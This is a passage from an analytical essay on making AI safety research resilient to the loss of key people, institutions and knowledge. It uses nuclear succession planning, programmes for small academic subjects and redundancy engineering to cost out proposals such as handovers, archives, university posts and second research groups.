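| Engineer who runs the computing cluster, leaves this year, has written partial notes | 5 | 4 | 20 | Act immediately, with a dated replacement plan |
| Operations manager, leaves this year, has written clear procedures | 5 | 2 | 10 | Look ahead and start recruiting |
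| Lead theorist, has no plans to leave, has written nothing down | 1 | 5 | 5 | Decide what kind of replacement the post would need |

The theorist comes last, which seems wrong, because the organisation could hire another operations manager within months. The numbers are only ranks, so they don't measure how likely each person is to leave or how much would be lost. One could instead multiply the chance that each person leaves this year by the time a successor would need to learn the job. If the engineer has a 90% chance of leaving and a successor needs 36 months, the expected loss is about 32 months of learning. For the manager, a 90% chance and six months of learning give a loss of about five months. For the theorist, even a 20% chance of an unexpected departure and 48 months of learning give nearly ten, so the theorist ranks above the manager.

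In 2007, TVA had scores for 11,816 posts. Only 12 scored 20 or more, so the method narrowed the problem to a manageable list. But 48 posts had the highest replacement rating, 5, and 30 of those had a total score of just 5 because their holders were not due to leave for years. To cover such cases, the IAEA recommends a plan for anyone with a replacement rating of 5, whatever their total score.

AI safety groups should give that rule more weight than the total. A power company can predict most retirements from its employees' ages, but age would not have predicted that the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team would resign within days of each other.

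Managers also tend to confuse being good at a job with being hard to replace, so the IAEA advises them to review the ratings together. Kosilov gives two examples from TVA. One specialist was the only person who could analyse failures in wire and cable. Another was an expert on how structures respond to vibration and stress, and represented the company on industry committees, but two colleagues had most of the same knowledge, so TVA would have lost much less if that expert had left.

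For the riskiest posts, a manager interviews the employee and draws up a plan. TVA's questionnaire asked what people would tell a successor if they had one day left, what they had learned the hard way and what they knew about past major errors. The plan might include written procedures, training or shadowing. It might also include changing the equipment or the process so that nobody needs the rare skill. Research groups could do this more often by replacing home-made software with standard tools.

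The method has long been used in practice, but its effect has not really been tested, so it is hard to tell how well it works. According to Kosilov, the nuclear group's staff turnover from 1999 was 74%, and it managed to bring another reactor into service in 2007. But there was no comparison group of similar plants that didn't use the scores. The IAEA suggests that a programme might count as successful if it fulfils more than 80% of its plans, but this measures whether people did the interviews and training, not whether their successors knew enough.

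### Protecting small subjects

A research group in Mainz tracks Germany's small academic subjects, with figures going back to 1997. Mainz Academy's *Project Description* defines a small subject as one with no more than three professorships at any one university. The Federal Ministry of Research's *Small Disciplines* reports a total of 161 subjects with 2,701 professorships, and about 80% of the subjects are in the humanities and social sciences. That is an average of about 17 professorships per subject, plus the professors' students and assistants, compared with the 11 people McAleese counted in AI control.

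The German count has been fairly steady. Wissenschaftsmanagement, a magazine on research management, reported in 2015 that 119 small subjects had been largely stable since 1997, although trends differed between groups of subjects. *Differenzierung und Entdifferenzierung von Disziplinen* (Bahlmann and Schmidt, 2019) counted 153 subjects with 2,529 professorships. The later total is 172 professorships higher, but eight extra subjects of average size would account for about 130 of those, so much of the growth may come from adding subjects to the list.

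Stability doesn't prove that the monitoring helped, because nobody knows what the universities would have cut without it. The state of Baden-Württemberg went further and announced five measures for its small subjects, including a fund. According to the science news service idw, the package would run for three years at first and then be evaluated. The planned evaluation makes this a better design, since the national count can't substitute for one.

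England spent much more. The Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE) ran a programme for "strategically important and vulnerable" subjects from 2005 to 2011, with a budget of £350 million. According to the government news site WiredGov, these included physics, chemistry, engineering, mathematics, modern languages and quantitative social science. To qualify, a subject had to be both important to the country and in demonstrable need of help.

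HEFCE paid consultants to evaluate the programme. They found that it had sustained courses, built research capacity and given value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Hefce help crucial for vital but vulnerable subjects, report finds* (2011). HEFCE's *Strategically Important and Vulnerable Subjects* (2011) describes the same evaluation more cautiously, reporting that projects that supported the supply of teaching and research seemed particularly effective. The effect of encouraging more students to apply was hard to separate from other influences on them, and the evaluators couldn't establish whether the programme had dealt with the root causes of the subjects' vulnerability.

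This is encouraging for AI safety, because the field lacks people who can supervise beginners and permanent jobs for them once they are trained. MATS already turns away most of its applicants, so the field hardly needs a campaign to attract more beginners.

Postgraduate numbers in the protected subjects had grown well, but HEFCE also noticed that much of the growth came from international students. A fall in their numbers could have threatened whole courses across those subjects. AI safety's fellowships in Berkeley are similarly exposed to American visa rules.

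The German census is the cheapest idea to copy. A yearly census of AI safety researchers might cost a funder one or two salaries. It would be more useful if it included a version of the IAEA's competence matrix, a grid with skills along the top and staff down the side. In the IAEA's example, three of a unit's five people are about to leave, after which the unit will be short-staffed in four of its five skills. Unlike a headcount, a grid like this for AI safety would show which methods only one group can use.

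### The case for duplication

Most of the proposals below involve having two of something, which managers usually regard as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau defended this kind of duplication in a 1969 paper that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes at length. He argued that an organisation can be more reliable than any of its parts. If a project has 100 essential steps, each with a 99% chance of going right, the whole project succeeds only 37% of the time. If every step has an independent backup that is just as good, each step fails one time in 10,000 and the project succeeds 99% of the time.

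Landau's second argument, which matters more for research, is that an organisation with no overlap can't discover its own mistakes because it has nothing to compare its results with. In a passage from Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau recommends running competing strategies at the same time but separately, so that each serves as a control for the others. Deciding on one plan too early looks efficient only because nobody can see what the alternatives would have achieved.

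All this arithmetic assumes independence. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases where engineers relied on that assumption and were wrong. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both received a number too large to handle. In 1989 an engine exploded in the tail of a DC-10 airliner, and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, although each had its own pumps and fluid. Two research groups could likewise fail together because they share a mistaken assumption, as in the first case, or a building, as in the second.

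Downer adds that somebody has to decide which of the copies to trust, and that at some point whoever decides has no backup. In 1989, the crew of a twin-engine British Midland airliner shut down the working engine instead of the damaged one and crashed near Kegworth. When two research groups disagree, a funder or company must similarly choose which to believe, and a bad choice wastes the work of the group that was right.

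Scott Sagan's article on nuclear guards, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warns that an extra unit can itself bring down the others. A second aircraft engine protects against the first one stopping, but it is also another engine that could catch fire. If each research group has a chance q of causing a scandal or accident that stops all n of them, the common shock in the earlier P(loss) formula is no longer fixed, but becomes

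c = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1% and each group's own chance of losing the know-how at 10%, the yearly risk is 10.9% with one group, 3.0% with two, 3.1% with three and 4.0% with four. Adding a second group therefore cuts the risk sharply, but adding a third raises it slightly. q is usually much smaller than 1% because most research groups can't stop the whole field, though it might be substantial for a group that works with dangerous capabilities.

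Ghaffarzadegan's simulation suggests how such a risk could grow. The number of guards rises, but the capacity to vet and supervise them stays the same, so each new guard is more likely than the last to be a terrorist. Security improves at first, then declines before it reaches the target. Shirking makes this worse. Overconfidence doesn't cause a decline on its own, but it leaves the system more vulnerable to damage by an insider. Terrorist infiltration is a minor concern in AI safety, but the number of organisations is growing rapidly while the number of people who can judge their work is fairly fixed.

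Ghaffarzadegan cites two other specialists who responded to Sagan. One accused him of overstating the pitfalls, and the other doubted that guards were redundant in the engineer's sense, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted Sagan's argument and extended it to almost any decision about how many people to assign to safety-critical work. The doubt about guards also applies to research, since three people who read a large laboratory's papers carefully are not a backup for it if they could not run its experiments.

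### Hubs outside the Bay Area and London

The field clusters in two places, so the obvious remedy is to build up a third. Mila in Montreal and the European AI Office are among several possible starting points. Astralis and the German-backed GTR fund could fund more work in Europe without money from the field's main donor.

A hub of 15 researchers would cost about $3.8 million a year, assuming $250,000 per researcher including overheads, as do the other estimates below. This is about 0.2% of the philanthropic funding forecast for 2026, so money isn't the main obstacle. A hub of beginners would need experienced researchers to teach them, most of whom want to stay near each other. If mentors supervised by video from Berkeley, the new hub would depend on Berkeley and stop working if the hub there did.

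There is no direct evidence that a third hub makes a field more durable. The argument for one is that it could help the field survive specific shocks, such as a change in visa rules or an American law against some type of research. This is a good argument for those cases. It implies that the hub should be in another country and have at least two senior people in each topic it is meant to preserve, so a small office in Chicago would achieve very little.

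### Government institutes

Governments have done more than anyone to give the field a second kind of employer. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, published on 30 November 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung became vice-chair in September and also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Like Paul Christiano, she divides her time between several jobs, but the institute has at least three people leading it.

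In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is slightly more than all philanthropic funders except Coefficient Giving gave to the field in 2025, although the institute may spend it over several years. A further £100 million will go to a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity.

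The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has been less stable, and in 2026 it lost its director and most of Christiano's time. Nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of these institutes in November 2024, so other governments can carry on if one loses interest.

A government body like Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't need a donor, and could still pay its staff if Coefficient stopped giving. Its great weakness is that it depends on ministers. It is a directorate of a government department, not a separate legal body, so a minister can change its purpose or merge it with something else, much as Oxford's philosophy faculty could stop the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring. The government announced the institute's new money in a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)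 presents first as a way to spread the benefits of AI and help British AI companies grow. A government that came to see those aims as conflicting with safety could easily put them first.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with developments in America and China, but says it is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Companies may be less willing to show an unreleased model to a tester who might later help regulate them.

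The institutes may also be less independent of the rest of the field than one would expect from their budgets. Coefficient Giving helped pay for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests from Stanford, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology. It reports that national institutes have adopted tests of this kind. Sharing tests saves money and makes results comparable, but if a test misses a dangerous skill, every government that uses it will miss that skill too, much as Ariane 5's second computer failed from the same fault as the first. Members of the network would protect each other better if at least two of them developed their own tests.

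### University posts and doctorates

Universities can offer a job for life, which neither donors nor ministers can. A tenured professor can keep working on an unfashionable question after the original donor stops funding it. Coefficient Giving considers support for doctorates and career changes one of the most effective ways to increase the number of technical researchers. Some recipients of its scholarships have started research organisations.

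Keeping a research topic alive at universities takes few people. If ten professors each work for 30 years, one retires every three years on average. If one doctorate in ten leads to a professorship in the topic, replacing them takes about three new doctorates a year. A professor with four doctoral students might cost $570,000 a year, assuming $80,000 for each student. Most of that funding would continue after the loss of a donor if the university paid it.

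Donors who want durability should pay for permanent posts as well as institutes, because a university can close a group much more easily than it can dismiss a tenured professor. Oxford closed two institutes in little more than a year, and New York University's alignment group ended in 2024. The next holder of a chair may still have no interest in the last one's subject, as happened in invariant theory, so a donor could name the subject in the title of the post.

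The more serious objection to doctorates is that they take four or five years, and many people in the field expect AI to change beyond recognition before then. If they are right, a new student will graduate too late. But people have made that argument for years, and someone who started a doctorate in 2021 could be supervising others now. A reasonable funder would pay for both fellowships and doctorates, because nobody knows how long the work will be needed.

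This proposal has better evidence behind it than most. The English evaluation favoured spending on supply, and Times Higher Education reported the evaluators' conclusion that the protected subjects would have suffered without the extra support. The studies of dismissed German mathematicians showed how much good supervisors matter to doctoral students. Neither the evaluation nor the studies were about AI.

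### Two groups on each important question

Suppose a company asks whether a safeguard works, and a research group has a 20% chance of getting the answer wrong. If two such groups study the question independently, they will disagree 32% of the time, which at least warns everyone that one of them is wrong. When they agree, they will be right 94% of the time.

If half of each group's errors come from a shared source, such as the same flawed test, the groups will disagree only 18% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 86% of the time. That is not much better than the 80% the company would get from a single group, but it has paid for two and would probably be much more confident than it should be.

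AI control already has something like a second group. Redwood Research pioneered the work with support from Coefficient Giving, which reports that the UK AI Security Institute now works on it too. McAleese's table doesn't show this because it gives each organisation only one category. The two groups have different employers, countries and sources of money, so control is less fragile than the count of 11 researchers suggests. They may still share methods and assumptions, since the institute learned much of the subject from Redwood.

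The best candidates for a second research group are questions where one group's answer might decide whether a company releases a model. A second group of ten for a neglected topic would cost about $2.5 million. For most other questions, an occasional replication by a visiting researcher is enough. Duplicating the whole field would be excessive. Matching all 604 technical staff in McAleese's count would cost about $150 million a year, or 8% of the forecast for 2026, but there aren't 604 more experienced people to hire.

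The drug–gene study supports this proposal, but no one has tested whether deliberately funding a second team makes findings more reliable. The second team would also have to do its own dull checks rather than assume the first had done them.

### Deputies, succession plans and handovers

The IAEA lists about a dozen ways to pass knowledge from one employee to another, including shadowing, job rotation and mentoring. It also suggests hiring retired staff for short periods. AI safety already has some examples, such as Jacob Hilton's period in charge of the Alignment Research Center and Christiano's continued work at CAISI one day a week.

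Whether a small organisation can afford to have two people in one job during a handover depends on how long the job takes to learn. A successor who learns a job alone in a year, improving steadily, loses the organisation about six months of work. If two months alongside the predecessor halved the learning time, the organisation would save three months of work for two months of extra salary (about $42,000), which is barely worth the trouble. For a job that takes three years to learn, the same two months would save nine months of work if they also halved the learning time. It therefore makes sense to score posts by how hard they are to refill, and to arrange long handovers only for the hard ones.

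A handover also depends on the departing person's willingness to help, and people who quit after a quarrel or are fired rarely spend two months training a successor. Having deputies is safer because they learn the job before anyone plans to leave. Even a perfect handover is wasted if the new team doesn't last, as happened when OpenAI moved projects from its AGI Readiness team to its Mission Alignment team.

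Nuclear plants have used these methods for decades, but nobody has measured well how much knowledge they save. Research also involves fewer routine tasks than running a reactor. This is still one of the easiest proposals to try, because an organisation can begin without asking a funder, a university or a government.

### Publishing failures and keeping copies

Google DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders and David Matolcsi's account of the problems in ARC's agenda were both voluntary. A funder could make such reports normal by paying about $10,000 for two weeks of writing at the end of every project. TVA's questions would be a good starting point for these reports, especially those about mistakes and lessons learned the hard way.

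Nobody gets a job for a well-written account of a failed project, so the funder should pay for the time researchers spend writing one. Companies object that accounts of their failures might help competitors, and a few failed safety methods might help someone build a more dangerous system. A company or funder could keep those accounts private for a fixed number of years, provided somebody outside the original team had a copy and a date for reviewing it.

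Written records can only include what their writers know, as Fogbank showed. This should be less of a problem for reports on failed research, since the researchers at least know what they tried. But no one has tested whether such reports save later AI safety teams any time.

Archives would cost even less, perhaps $100,000 a year for storage and a part-time archivist to copy the forums, code and data that researchers cite. A mirror that updates itself automatically will also copy a deletion or a corrupted file, so it can fail along with the original, as Ariane 5's backup did. The archive should therefore consist of dated copies that nobody can alter, held by different organisations in different countries. These would survive almost any shock that the field itself survived.

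An archive is no use to readers who don't know what to look for, but textbooks and AI search can help them. A chapter on abandoned approaches might be the most valuable part of a new textbook, though it is probably the part its author would least want to write.

### What to pay for first

The following table starts with the cheapest proposal. The costs are rough, and the last column gives the kind of evidence behind each one.

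| Proposal | Loss it mainly guards against | Rough cost | Would it survive a common shock? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on abandoned work | Knowledge | $10,000 per project | Yes, once public | Individual cases, no test |
| Two-month handover | Person | $42,000 per departure | No, the organisation must survive | Long nuclear practice, no controlled test |
| Independent archives | Knowledge | $100,000 a year | Yes, with separate owners and countries | Individual cases, no test |
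| Professor with four students | Person and knowledge | $570,000 a year | Loss of a donor, if the university pays | English evaluation and German dismissals |
| Second group of ten | Host, person and knowledge | $2.5 million a year | Only with a different funder and methods | Association in drug–gene research |
| New hub of 15 | Host | $3.8 million a year | A national law or visa rule, but not the loss of a shared donor | None directly |
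| Government institute | Host and person | Tens of millions a year or more | Loss of a donor, but not a hostile government | None on durability |

If the field could fund only one protection against each type of loss, it should probably choose public reports to preserve knowledge, deputies to cover for key people, and permanent university posts to guard against the loss of host institutions. None of these would help much with a false assumption that everyone shares. The best remedy for that is a second group that uses different methods, which is one reason to fund one even though it costs more.

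The field can afford several of these measures at once. In one year, a funder could pay for 20 handovers, an archive, five professors with their students, a second group in one neglected topic and reports on 50 abandoned projects for about $6.8 million. That is less than 0.4% of what philanthropic funders expected to give in 2026. Finding five suitable professors and a few people to lead the second group would be much harder than finding the money.

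The cheap measures are also the most urgent. A departing researcher has to write handover notes before leaving, while a donor who doesn't endow a chair this year can still do so next year.
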